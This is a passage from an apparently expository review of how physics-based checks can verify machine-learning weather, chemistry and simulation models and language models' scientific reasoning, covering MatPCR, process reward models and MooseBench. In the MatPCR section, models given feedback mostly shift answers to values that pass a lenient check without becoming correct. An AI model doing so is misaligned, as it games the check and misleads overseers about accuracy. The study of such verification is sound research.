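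Between days 3 and 10, the network had a slightly lower average error. But over a few days in September 2023, its vertical air motion, which helps produce rain, was about 40% weaker than in a physics-based forecast on the same grid. Its winds and pressures also became less consistent with each other as the forecast went on. Forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri more than five days ahead made the storm too weak. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and Pangu-Weather gave 986 hectopascals and the European model 957, while the actual pressure was 944.

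Smoothing can produce both the good score and the weak storm. Suppose 10 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two towns, and nobody can tell which. A forecaster who picks one town is wrong half the time, and then has a squared error of 100 for each town, so the total squared error averages 100. A forecaster who predicts 5 millimetres for both towns always has a total squared error of 50, even though that outcome is impossible. A network trained to reduce squared error learns to smooth the weather in the same way. Bonavita left open how much of Pangu-Weather's advantage came from smoothing.

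*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) has since turned these comparisons into a standard set of tests and applied them to ten-day forecasts started on every day of 2020. It compared each model with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. Relative to ERA5, Pangu-Weather's atmosphere lost 0.27% of its water per day over the ten days, while Google's GraphCast gained 0.18%. NeuralGCM, which combines a network with a solver for the physical equations, gained only 0.02%. Even the trusted European physics-based model lost 0.10%.

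NeuralGCM also kept the mass of dry air almost constant. This result is weaker evidence, because the calculation for NeuralGCM used surface pressure from ERA5, and surface pressure determines nearly all of the mass.

One of the tests shows that a forecast can have a small residual for one physical law and still violate another balance. The thickness of a layer of air should match its temperature, a condition called hydrostatic balance. The calculation is approximate, so even ERA5 has a residual. The networks' residuals fell below ERA5's as their forecasts became smoother. After ten days, a network called FuXi had the smallest hydrostatic residual of all, although the calculation had to ignore humidity because FuXi's archived forecasts don't include it. But the imbalance between its winds and pressures was 29 metres per second greater than in ERA5. A check that flags only large hydrostatic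 residuals would have missed this problem. For an approximate law like this one, a check should also flag residuals well below the normal level.

Some of the better evidence that a physical law can improve predictions comes from Subramaniam (2025), *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*. Subramaniam found that a soft constraint penalizing the hydrostatic residual lowered the error of many forecast quantities, especially beyond 7 to 10 days. It also made Hurricane Irma stronger and more realistic in a ten-day forecast, although such a penalty might be expected to encourage more smoothing.

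More accurate models usually have more realistic physics too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, scored seven forecasting systems on 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and tropical cyclones. They calculated 25 physical quantities, such as how fast winds carry moisture into a region, and compared them with ERA5. The systems ranked in nearly the same order by these scores as by ordinary error, with a correlation of 0.89, though it was lower for tropical cyclones, at 0.70. In one cyclone, Meari, the errors of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary measures, but their physics scores were 9.5 points apart on a scale of 100. Wang and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

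The American GFS, the only one of the seven models that solves the physical equations, had the lowest overall physics score. It scored 26.8, while the networks scored 35.5 to 46.0. The comparison favoured the networks, which started from ERA5 data, but scoring GFS against its own record of the weather raised its score only to 30.3. A model can follow the equations closely and still misplace winds and moisture, for example because its starting conditions are slightly wrong.

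### Forces that heat the water

Learned models of the forces between atoms allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can train the same kind of network with and without energy conservation built in. In the first version, the network predicts the energy of a group of atoms and calculates each force as the slope of that energy, which guarantees that the forces conserve energy. In the second, the network predicts the forces directly, which is two to three times faster but doesn't guarantee that they conserve energy.

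Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, trained both versions on liquid water. The direct version's force error was only about 30% higher, but in a simulation that should have kept the energy constant, it heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), enough to bring room-temperature water to its boiling point in roughly ten picoseconds. ORB, a general-purpose model with direct forces, heated it ten times faster.

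A thermostat can hide this. Bigi and colleagues used a type that Braun and colleagues recommend based on their work on the flying ice cube. It kept the average temperature of the ORB simulation within about one degree of the 300-kelvin target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. A thermostat that acts on each atom separately corrected these temperatures. At the strength needed, it also made the water molecules diffuse about five times more slowly, which cancelled the gain in computing speed.

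Bigi and colleagues also found that a network that predicts both kinds of force is a good compromise. The simulation uses the fast direct forces for most steps and corrects them with the energy-conserving ones every eighth step. It takes about 20% longer than a simulation that uses only direct forces, and the results are almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conserving model.

Later work suggests that some tasks may not need energy conservation. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a model that predicts forces and energy with separate networks, so the forces may not be consistent with the energy. Each network beat leading models on the benchmarks it was built for. Together they also outperformed an energy-conserving model at relaxation, which moves atoms to positions where the forces on them vanish. The review *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) also says that forces predicted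 directly, rather than derived from the energy, may be good enough for some relaxations, although the atoms may never settle into final positions. In simulations of motion over time, failing to conserve energy affects many of the results.

Calculating forces from an energy doesn't guarantee a stable simulation. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) compares three versions of one model. The first predicted forces directly and, as expected, failed to conserve energy. The second calculated forces from an energy but also failed, because it considered only each atom's nearest neighbours and the energy jumped whenever the list of neighbours changed. The third made the transition between lists smooth and did conserve energy. Training also matters. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) reports that an insufficiently trained copy of a model drifted in energy over 100 times more than the finished model with the same design.

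A model can also conserve energy perfectly even though it has learned the wrong energies. In *MatCalc*, Liu, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 17 properties of materials and found that accuracy depended largely on the training data, which come from approximate quantum calculations. For eight properties, models trained on a better approximation had median errors of at most 7% against experiment, compared with up to 22% for models trained on an older one. An energy-conservation check can't detect this difference, because forces from either approximation can conserve energy.

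### Reactions that lose atoms

Chemical reactions rearrange atoms and electrons without creating or destroying any. Many neural networks predict the products of a reaction by writing the molecules as text, and nothing prevents such a network from leaving out an atom.

In *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025) built FlowER, a model that can't create or destroy atoms or electrons. It starts with a fixed set of atoms and a table of the electrons that each atom keeps or shares in bonds, then predicts changes to the table that must add up to zero. They trained it on reaction steps reconstructed from patents and compared it with two versions of a text-writing model.

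| | FlowER | Text model | Text model with every hydrogen written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that conserve all atoms and electrons | All, by construction | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| First-choice pathway correct | 88.8% | 92.0% | 89.2% |

The models that usually violated the conservation law were slightly more accurate by this measure. The conservation figures probably include many lower-ranked predictions, since a fully correct pathway can't lose atoms.

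FlowER did better on other measures. It predicted single steps more accurately, and it found the correct pathway more often when each model could offer two or more. The difference was largest when data were scarce, so a built-in law seems to help most when a model has too few examples to learn the law from. After training on only 500 steps, FlowER got about 35% of single steps right on the first guess, while the text model got almost none.

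About 5% of FlowER's predictions were still chemically invalid. In a few of them, an oxygen atom had four bonds instead of the usual two. Detecting this error requires counting bonds, because the atom count would be correct.

### Enforcing a law or testing with it

When a designer builds a law into a model, checking that law can reveal only programming errors, not how well the model has learned the physics. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) makes this distinction in a set of 14 tests for learned force models, each of which checks a condition that every real energy function satisfies.

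In one test, the program moves one atom and measures how the force on a second atom changes, then moves the second and measures how the force on the first changes. If the forces come from a single energy, the two changes must match. A model that calculates its forces from an energy passes automatically, so the test is informative only for models that predict forces directly.

Hänseroth and Dreßler tested 64 models and found that models with similar reported accuracy differed in their test results by a factor of about 100. Extra training had reduced one model's ordinary errors but damaged its energy function so badly that simulations failed. The tests don't show whether a model has learned the right chemistry, because a wrong energy function can still be self-consistent.

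An overseer therefore has to know which laws are built in. For example, many force models are guaranteed to handle rotations of a molecule correctly, but not its mirror image. Testing such a model with reflections can expose real faults, while rotation tests are almost useless.

| Model | Law enforced | A check that is still informative |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian network | Its own learned energy stays constant | Does the true energy stay constant? |
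| Constrained climate network | Energy, water and radiation balance in each column | Are the separate terms right, including in a warmer climate? |
| Forces calculated from an energy | No net work around a closed path | Do all the types of motion have the right share of energy? |
| FlowER | Atoms and electrons balance | Does each atom have a possible number of bonds? |

Checking a model against a physical law is less informative, but still useful, when the law was a soft constraint in training. Training reduces the residual at the points it samples, so a small residual at those points is weak evidence. The residual at other points, or for a law left out of the loss, is better evidence.

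A designer can sometimes make a model's output obey a physical law and still test whether the network's own predictions obey it. The forces that atoms exert on one another must sum to zero, but a network that predicts each force directly doesn't ensure this. ORB, one such network, removes the net force from its predictions. The corrected forces always sum to zero, so checking their sum is pointless. But if the program also records how much it subtracted, an overseer can see how far the original predictions were from obeying the law.

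## Can a model's written reasoning be checked against physics?

A language model interprets an experiment in sentences, so a program checking its answer must first find a claim that physics constrains, such as an angle, a size or a statement that a material is stable. Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, built MatPCR, a benchmark that does this for materials science.

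### Testing an angle against Bragg's law

X-rays that pass through a powdered crystal scatter strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. Bragg's law gives the relation:

λ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, d is the spacing and 2θ is the angle between the incoming and the scattered beam. A plot of the measurement has 2θ along the bottom and a peak at each angle of strong scattering.

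Suppose a model receives such a plot for silicon, made with X-rays of wavelength 0.154 nanometres, and writes that it shows a peak at 40°. The program finds the number in the text, halves it and calculates d = 0.154 / (2 sin 20°) = 0.225 nanometres. It then compares the claim with silicon's known pattern, where the nearest peaks are at 28.4° and 47.3°. The program accepts anything within 0.5° of a real peak, so it flags this claim but would accept a claim of 28.8°.

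Three of MatPCR's six families of checks use measured data: X-ray patterns, electron microscope images and Raman spectra, which record how a material's vibrations change the colour of laser light. The other three use the Materials Project, a public database of material properties calculated from quantum mechanics.

| Family | What the model states | What the program accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Diffraction | The angle of an X-ray peak | An angle within 0.5° of a peak in the material's reference pattern |
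| Microscopy | The size of a feature | Any size up to the width of the whole image, which the program works out from the scale bar |
| Spectra | The position of a Raman peak | A position within 5 cm⁻¹ of a real peak that stands out from the noise |
| Stability | Whether the material is stable | "Stable" if its energy is at most 0.05 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable alternative, otherwise "unstable" |
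| Metallicity | Whether it is a metal | "Metal" if the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to conduct, is at most 0.05 electronvolts, and "non-metal" if it is at least 0.20 |
| Magnetism | Whether it is magnetic, and how strongly | An answer that matches the calculated net magnetisation, with any stated strength correct to within a factor of ten |

For band gaps between 0.05 and 0.20 electronvolts, the metallicity check returns "undecided", because the calculations are not accurate enough to settle the matter.

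Only some of these are invariant checks in the strict sense. For example, no feature of any material can be larger than the image that contains it. The last three families compare the model's answer with a database's answer, so they are closer to an answer key, though nobody had to write it by hand. To test a claim about a new material, an overseer would have to run the quantum calculation first.

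MatPCR tests exactly one claim per question and leaves the rest of the reasoning unchecked, although Kurban and colleagues describe their measure as the physical consistency of a reasoning chain. An answer is excluded from the results if it contains no claim that the program can read. This happened with about half of GPT-4o's answers on spectra, but the problem disappeared in a small follow-up test when the researchers reworded the question.

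### Auditing the checks

Before testing any models, Kurban and colleagues planted violations in 10%, 30% and 50% of a set of real reference data, and the checks found all of them. This is good evidence that the code works, but weaker evidence of how many violations the checks would catch in real answers, because the planted errors were the kinds they look for. The exercise also exposed a bug in the magnetism check, which tested whether a calculated magnetisation was exactly zero and so misfired on 82 of 3,000 materials whose value was tiny but not zero.

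Next, a person reviewed claims by two models that the checks had flagged, and decided whether each was a real violation.

| Family | Flags reviewed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Diffraction | 101 | 77.2% |
| Microscopy | 105 | 88.6% |
| Spectra | 495 | 92.7% |
| Stability | 107 | 95.3% |
| Metallicity | 114 | 94.7% |
| Magnetism | 115 | 92.2% |

Of the 23 false flags on diffraction, 16 were for angles within 1° of a real peak, just outside the tolerance. The spectra check first had a precision of only 72.8%, and the researchers rewrote it because its definition of a peak didn't match a person's judgment on noisy data. Only one person judged each flag, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

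The confirmed diffraction errors were mostly simple. In about 70% of them, the model had misread the gridlines or the scale of the axis.

### Consistent answers and correct ones

Across nine models, the share of checkable answers that passed ranged from 0.555 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to 0.774 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. More expensive or more recent models were not always more consistent. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all nine.

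The scores depend heavily on how demanding each check is. On microscopy, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite passed every time, but that check is easy to satisfy. If an image is 500 nanometres wide, a model can report a 40-nanometre particle as 400 nanometres and pass. On spectra, the scores ran from 0.07 to 0.83. On diffraction, the small model that the researchers ran themselves beat the commercial models' combined score at a tolerance of 0.25° but fell behind it at 1°.

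To compare consistency with accuracy, Kurban and colleagues also scored four of the models by stricter standards on diffraction, spectra and stability. An angle, for example, had to be within 0.1° of the nearest true peak. On average, the two measures differed on 22.2% of answers, some of which were consistent but inaccurate and others accurate but inconsistent.

On diffraction, the typical result was a wrong answer that passed the check, such as 28.8° for silicon's peak, which is at 28.4°. One model gave 36 such answers out of 62.

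Many answers about stability were right by the strict standard but failed the check, because the check and the database label define "stable" differently. For example, the database labels a material unstable when its energy is 0.03 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable alternative, but the check counts the same material as stable enough. It therefore flags a model that correctly answers "unstable". A check based on a true invariant would never flag a correct answer, because every correct answer satisfies the invariant. In a random sample of 3,000 materials, the check and the label disagree on 19%.

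On spectra, the two measures disagreed less, on 4% to 11% of answers, mainly because so many answers failed both.

### How a check's errors shift the reported rate

A consistency rate is only as good as the check behind it, and Kurban and colleagues give an exact formula for the distortion. Let τ be the true share of answers that contain a violation, d the check's recall, and f the share of clean answers that it wrongly flags. The check flags τd of the answers correctly and (1 − τ)f wrongly, so

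reported rate = 1 − τd − (1 − τ)f.

The true rate is 1 − τ. Subtracting it gives

reported rate − true rate = τ(1 − d) − (1 − τ)f.

Missed violations raise the reported rate, and false flags lower it. The formula also holds if τ is the share of wrong answers, which is what an overseer cares about most. For the invented check described earlier, with 30% of outputs wrong, 40% recall and 5% of right outputs flagged, the difference is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.145, so 84.5% of the outputs passed although only 70% were right.

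If recall is perfect, the first term vanishes and the reported rate can only be too low. Kurban and colleagues rely on this to argue that their rates do not overstate consistency. For example, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a reported rate of 0.50 on diffraction, but its true rate would be about 0.61 if 22.8% of the flags were false, as in the audit.

But they showed perfect recall only for planted errors. The two terms cancel when the number of violations the check misses equals the number of clean answers it wrongly flags, meaning its recall equals its precision. So if the diffraction check finds less than about 77% of real violations, the reported rates are too high. Testing this would require reviewing a sample of the answers that passed, but the audit covered only flagged ones.

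### Telling the model what it violated

Checks can also be used to prompt a model to revise its answers. In a second experiment, a program tested each answer and, if it failed, sent the model the violated constraint and a request to revise, up to twice. The researchers included only the diffraction and spectra families, because in the others the feedback would reveal too much about the answer (if "stable" is marked wrong, for example, only one alternative remains).

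As controls, they gave the same four models a chance to revise without any feedback from the checks.

| | Consistent before | Consistent after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with feedback | 0.338 | 0.439 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with feedback | 0.521 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o, with feedback | 0.434 | 0.593 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with feedback | 0.373 | 0.639 |
| All four, told only to double-check | 0.349 | 0.339 |
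| All four, asked only to reconsider | 0.358 | 0.342 |

Feedback raised consistency in every model, while unaided self-checking made no significant difference. Kurban and colleagues stress that feedback never turned a passing answer into a failing one, but the design guaranteed this, since the program asked for revisions only when an answer had failed. In the controls, models also revised passing answers and made some of them fail. Feedback still did better in the fairer comparison, which includes only the answers that failed at first. By the published figures, about 27% of these passed after feedback, compared with about 8% after double-checking and 4% after reconsidering.

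After the feedback, about 310 of the 545 answers passed the check, but only about 104 were accurate (29.8% of the diffraction answers and 9.9% of the spectra answers). Kurban and colleagues conclude that most of the gain is "retreat, not correction", meaning that the models moved to values that pass the check but are seldom right. This is probably true, but they don't report accuracy before the feedback, so the exact split between retreat and correction is unknown.

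When a check accepts many values, a model whose answer is flagged can easily find another that passes. Suppose a crystal has 30 well-separated peaks between 10° and 80°, and the check accepts a 1° range of answers for each peak. A model that guesses at random in that range after a flag has a 43% chance of passing.

Repair can fail even when the flags are good. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derived a simple condition for when a flag should trigger a retry. Let R be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs, and D the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. If a fraction π of the flags are true, a retry gains πR answers per flag and loses (1 − π)D, so it helps only if

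π > D / (R + D).

Hegde measured R, the share of wrong answers that a retry corrects, at 12.3% for LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, on school arithmetic problems. If retries also made 20% of right answers wrong (an invented figure), more than 62% of flags would have to be correct for retrying to improve accuracy. Hegde's detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers, and 87.6% of its flags were correct, yet none of the retry policies significantly improved accuracy. Even if all 540 flags had been correct, retries would have fixed only about 66 answers. Stronger models repair more of their mistakes, but retrying still helps them only if enough of the flags are correct.

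### Replacing the check with a trained model

MatPCR's checks need a reference pattern, a scale bar or a database entry. To detect violations without one, Kurban and colleagues trained a small language model on 2,152 answers that the checks had already labelled. This verifier takes a description of the problem and the reasoning being checked, and estimates whether there is a violation.

Such detectors are often measured by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The verifier scored 0.850 on kinds of claim that had appeared in its training. The researchers then left each of the six families of checks out of training in turn and tested the verifier on the missing family. Its scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, close to guessing. When diffraction was left out,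 the verifier found only 3% of the diffraction violations at its normal setting.

An earlier version seemed to transfer well to magnetism, with an AUC of 0.867, but some source materials appeared in both the training and the test data. When the researchers separated the two, the score fell to 0.503, which is about chance. The verifier had apparently learned what familiar kinds of violations look like in text, which didn't help it detect unfamiliar kinds.

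Asking another language model to judge the reasoning worked worse on the familiar kinds, where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without special training, had an AUC of 0.447. In the separate tests by family, it reached 0.735 on microscopy, higher than the trained verifier scored on any family left out of its training. A stronger judge might do better throughout.

The least useful signal was the answering model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. The AUC was 0.315, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the model tended to be more confident when it was physically wrong. An overseer who checked only the least confident answers would have tended to miss the wrong ones.

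### Running every step

MatPCR tests one claim per answer. Other researchers try to judge every step, usually with a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. *SCI-PRM* (2026), for example, describes one that scores both scientific reasoning and calls to software tools. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary program to check the calculation and the units, and use the network only to judge whether the step makes sense in context.

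For this to work, the model has to write its solution in a fixed format. Each step names an operation from a list, such as "calculate kinetic energy", the earlier quantities it uses, and the resulting value and unit. The system then builds a solution as follows:

1. It keeps eight partial solutions and has the model propose four possible next steps for each.
2. The program runs each proposed step. It discards the step if an input has the wrong type, if the stated value differs from the computed one by more than about one part in 100,000, or if the units don't match. The unit comparison uses the Pint library.
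3. The network scores the steps that are left.
4. The system keeps the eight partial solutions with the best total scores and repeats the process until it reaches an answer.

The network needs training on mistakes that the program can't catch. Zi and colleagues made 140,000 of them by changing the formula in correct steps or swapping one quantity for another with the same unit, such as the final velocity for the initial one. Software then recalculated the result, so each wrong step had consistent arithmetic and units.

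| Test | Network alone | Program and network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in written solutions (average F1 score on ProcessBench) | 68.8 | 74.2 |
| Picking the best of eight solutions (average share correct) | 47.8% | 51.5% |

The F1 score combines success on flawed solutions with success on sound ones. For the second test, taking the most common of the eight answers gives 48.1%, and choosing a correct answer whenever one of the eight is correct would give 61.4%. The program also saved computing time by removing about 28% of the proposed steps before the network scored them. On 100 longer maths problems, a system that wrote ordinary Python code gave a wrong answer without an error message 21% of the time, compared with 5% for this system.

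These tests are mostly mathematics, where units rarely appear, so the gains must come largely from checking the arithmetic. On physics and chemistry questions, adding the program raised the average score by 3.6 points. Zi and colleagues attribute much of this gain to checking units and intermediate calculations, but don't separate the two.

Zi and colleagues acknowledge that a valid calculation "does not strictly guarantee scientific correctness". Their example is a 2-kilogram object moving at 3 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 joules. If the model calculates the momentum instead, it gets 2 × 3 = 6 kilogram-metres per second. The arithmetic and the unit are right for a momentum, so the program accepts the step. An overseer could catch this mistake by checking whether the final answer is in joules, as the question requires. That check wouldn't catch a model that used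 the initial velocity instead of the final one, because both have the same unit.

The check also relies on a language model to read the starting values and units from the question, and in about 5% of cases the model misses or misreads at least one. Every later step can then be valid but rest on a wrong number. The program can't evaluate some steps, so their assessment depends entirely on the network. These made up 4% of the steps in algebra and calculus problems but 38.5% in geometry.

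### Wrong plans, correctly carried out

How much these gaps matter depends on which mistakes models make. In Hegde's data, 67.1% of the wrong solutions contained no false equation. The model had misunderstood the question or chosen the wrong plan and then calculated correctly. A detector that looked only for signs of trouble within the solution reached an AUC of 0.741, but it flagged only 12% of the wrong-plan failures, compared with 18% of correct solutions.

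In one of the problems, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. The owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns $18. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, doubled the result and got $82. Its arithmetic was correct at every step. A unit check that treated eggs as a unit could have caught the error, because 16 eggs times 3 eggs gives square eggs, and eggs can't be subtracted from square eggs. If the model had instead added the three eaten eggs rather than subtracting them, its answer would have passed the check.

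Hegde also tried a metamorphic test. A program extracts the procedure from the written solution, changes one number in the question, and compares the procedure's answer to the new question with the model's. With eggs at $5, the procedure above gives $205, but the model answered $450, so its written steps did not describe how it handles the problem. The test rejected 81% of the solutions with a wrong plan or a misread question, but also 45.5% of the correct solutions. Solutions that passed were right 60.6% of the time, up from 31.6% before the test, which is a useful improvement for a weak model from one extra question.

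In physics, a wrong plan often begins with a wrong picture of the situation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, call this "modeling drift". In their example, a ball rolls along a horizontal rail, but the model writes down a height difference between the rail's ends. This makes the square of a speed negative, which is impossible. The model then sets the electric field in the problem to zero and continues, without correcting the height. A program that checked each intermediate result would have caught the error, but one that saw only the revised version might have found nothing wrong.

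*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, provides results for newer models and has since been updated with models from 2026. For each problem, software calculates the correct value of every intermediate quantity, so the checks have far more information than an overseer normally would. The researchers took 60 sound solutions and misstated a rule or formula in each without changing any numbers. The automatic checks flagged none of the altered solutions, and each of four language-model judges recognised at most about a third.

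Arithmetic mistakes are easier to find, but the checks still miss many. When a program recalculated the arithmetic that models had written out, 171 of 189 reviewed flags were real errors, a precision of 90.5%. This program and a language-model judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct final answers. Nearly all of those steps were calculation errors. The best of three process reward models was less precise, as three in four of its flags on such solutions were false.

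Experts also read 137 wrong answers from four of the newer models. Most of the mistakes were in the calculation and almost none were in units or dimensions, so a unit check would have found very few of them. In MatPCR, by contrast, confusion over the scale bar's unit or a faulty conversion caused 61% of the confirmed microscopy errors. The engineering problems state their units in the text, while the models in MatPCR had to read them from a picture.

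## Can checks find the wrong equations in simulation code that runs?

Checks can find the wrong equations if the code states its equations explicitly and someone has correctly written down which equations it should solve. Language models often write simulation code that runs without errors and produces plausible output but solves the wrong problem. Such code can still conserve mass and energy, because the wrong problem usually has conservation laws too.

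### Reading an equation off an input file

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in MOOSE, a widely used program for simulating heat, stress, fluid flow and similar phenomena. A MOOSE user writes an input file that lists the equation's terms, the boundary conditions and the material properties, and doesn't have to program the solution method.

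One of the requests in their benchmark, MooseBench, describes a substance spreading through a square one metre on each side. The diffusivity, which sets how fast it spreads, is 0.1 square metres per second. The left edge stays at zero concentration, a steady flow enters from the right, and the top and bottom are insulated. If c is the concentration and D the diffusivity, the equation is

∂c/∂t − D∇²c = 0.

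The first term is the rate at which the concentration changes, and the second is the effect of diffusion. MOOSE uses an integrated version of the equation, called the weak form, but each term still has its own entry, called a kernel, in the file. One kernel adds the change over time and another adds the diffusion. Boundary conditions have entries too, and MOOSE treats a boundary with no entry as insulated by default.

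A program can therefore recover the equation without running the simulation or consulting a language model. Song and colleagues' verifier does this in four steps:

1. It looks up each kernel in a table of 130 types, which gives the kind of term it adds and where to find its coefficient. It treats boundary and initial conditions in the same way.
2. It puts the result in a standard form. For example, it adds together two diffusion terms that act on the same variable, and it ignores an explicit "no flow" condition where that is already the default.
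3. It matches each item with one in the requested problem.
4. It marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved.

Suppose a model's file for the square gets two things wrong or unclear:

| Item | Requested | In the file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change over time | Present | Present | Satisfied |
| Diffusivity | 0.1 | 0.01 | Violated |
| Left edge | Concentration 0 | Concentration 0 | Satisfied |
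| Right edge | Inflow of 1 | A function the verifier can't evaluate | Unresolved |

Numbers must agree to one part in a million. A missing or unrequested term also counts as a violation. If the file contains a type of entry that isn't in the table, the verifier never accepts the file as a whole.

### Most of the code that ran was wrong

MooseBench has 220 requests, each with a reference file written by experts. Song and colleagues first asked three models to write an input file from each request alone. In a later experiment, the models wrote the specification they intended to follow before writing the file.

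| Model | Violated the reference, out of the files that ran | Satisfied every check | Unresolved only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From the request alone* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59 of 145 (41%) | 59 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66 of 112 (59%) | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55 of 91 (60%) | 30 | 6 |
| *Specification first* | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 of 132 (57%) | 39 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52 of 78 (67%) | 17 | 9 |
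| GPT-6 Luna | 73 of 110 (66%) | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97 of 143 (68%) | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 40 of 133 (30%) | 75 | 18 |

Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, produced only nine and eight files that ran.

A file counted as running if MOOSE started to solve it before reporting an error, or reported no error within two seconds. This test is weak, but the result hardly changes if we count only the first three models' files that ran to completion. Between 39% and 56% of those files violated the reference.

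Writing a specification first did not solve the problem, and newer models were not consistently better. However, Song and colleagues ran the OpenAI models with reasoning turned off and took one answer per request. The rates would probably be lower for models that reason before answering, and the study did not include the strongest current models.

The wrong files from the first three models mostly had errors in the physics. Of the 180 files, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 a wrong boundary condition, 30 a wrong, missing or extra term, and 24 a wrong initial condition, with some files having several of these errors. Seven differed from the request only in the size of the region or the length of the simulation.

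### How reliable is the verifier?

Song and colleagues tested the verifier on altered versions of the expert files. Some of the changes left the physics the same, such as renaming a variable or splitting one diffusion term into two. The verifier accepted all 962 files with these changes, while a simpler program that compared the files entry by entry flagged 742 of them.

The other changes were seeded errors, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier flagged 1,286 of the 1,313 errors and accepted none. Of the remaining 27, nine ended as unresolved and 18 left no equation for it to reconstruct.

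These errors, like MatPCR's planted violations, were of the kinds the program was built to find. Better evidence comes from the models' own files, which Song and colleagues ran for the first three models on 98 of the requests, comparing each solution with the reference solution. The solution was off by more than 1% for 56 of the 63 files with a violation and for 6 of the 48 that satisfied every check.

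Most of the errors in the first group were very large. The median error was 1.93 times the size of the correct solution. On this scale, a solution of zero everywhere would have an error of 1, and the correct solution with its sign reversed would have an error of 2.

If we count an error above 1% as a wrong output, the verifier had a precision of 89% and a recall of 90% (56 of 62) on the files for which it reached a verdict. Only 120 of the 294 files produced a solution that could be compared, and the verifier reached no verdict on nine of those. After seeing the first results, Song and colleagues also stopped checking the starting guess in steady problems. This was sensible, since the guess normally doesn't affect the answer, but it raised the precision from 85% to 89%.

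In one exception, a flagged file described the stretching of an elastic bar by an equivalent diffusion equation, so its solution was right and the flag was false. In two others, files that satisfied every check were off by about 100%. They had the right equations, but the substance changed sharply within a layer about 0.3 millimetres thick, and their grid, like the one in the reference file, was too coarse to show it. Comparing solutions on finer grids, the method that exposed the fault in the metal-plate program, would probably have revealed that the grids were too coarse.

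The experts had also made mistakes in the reference files. Song and colleagues had to correct 38 reaction terms in 34 of the 220 files, because MOOSE treats a positive coefficient as consumption and the files had the opposite sign. With that error, a substance that should have decayed would have increased. One of the benchmark's routine tests compares each reference with itself, which could not have revealed the problem. An invariant check might have, since the amount of a decaying substance in a closed container can't increase.

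### Five wrong simulations and a mass balance

Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with a substance diffusing through a rectangle with a round hole. The requested simulation has an impermeable wall around the hole, a source that adds the substance, a diffusivity that varies by location and a given starting distribution. They changed one thing at a time and got five simulations that ran to completion and looked plausible. Which of them would a mass balance catch?

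Whether a check can find the wrong equations depends on where it gets its figures. As in the lake example, the residual is the change that flows and sources don't explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region should start with 10 units, the source should add 4, and in a correct run 1 unit leaves through the outer edge, so 13 remain. One version of the check takes every figure from the run. The other takes the starting amount, the source and the sealed wall from the request, and only the final amount and the flow through the outer edge from the run.

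| Simulation | Start and end | Left through the outer edge | Residual, run's own figures | Residual, request's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As requested | 10 → 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The wall absorbs the substance | 10 → 10.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −3 |
| No source | 10 → 9.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −4 |
| Uniform diffusivity | 10 → 12.7 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady state instead of change over time | 25 → 25 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
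| Wrong starting distribution | 10 → 13.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

All five wrong simulations pass the first version because each one correctly conserves mass in the problem it actually solves. The second version catches three. It misses the wrong starting distribution because the right total amount starts in the wrong place, but it would catch a distribution with a different total. It could miss the absent source if the request also included a sink that removed the same amount.

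Neither version can catch the uniform diffusivity, because that error only changes how the substance moves around. To find it from the output, a program would have to divide the region into small cells and use the requested diffusivity to calculate how much should flow between them. That would test the requested equation, not just conservation of mass, and would require the whole specification.

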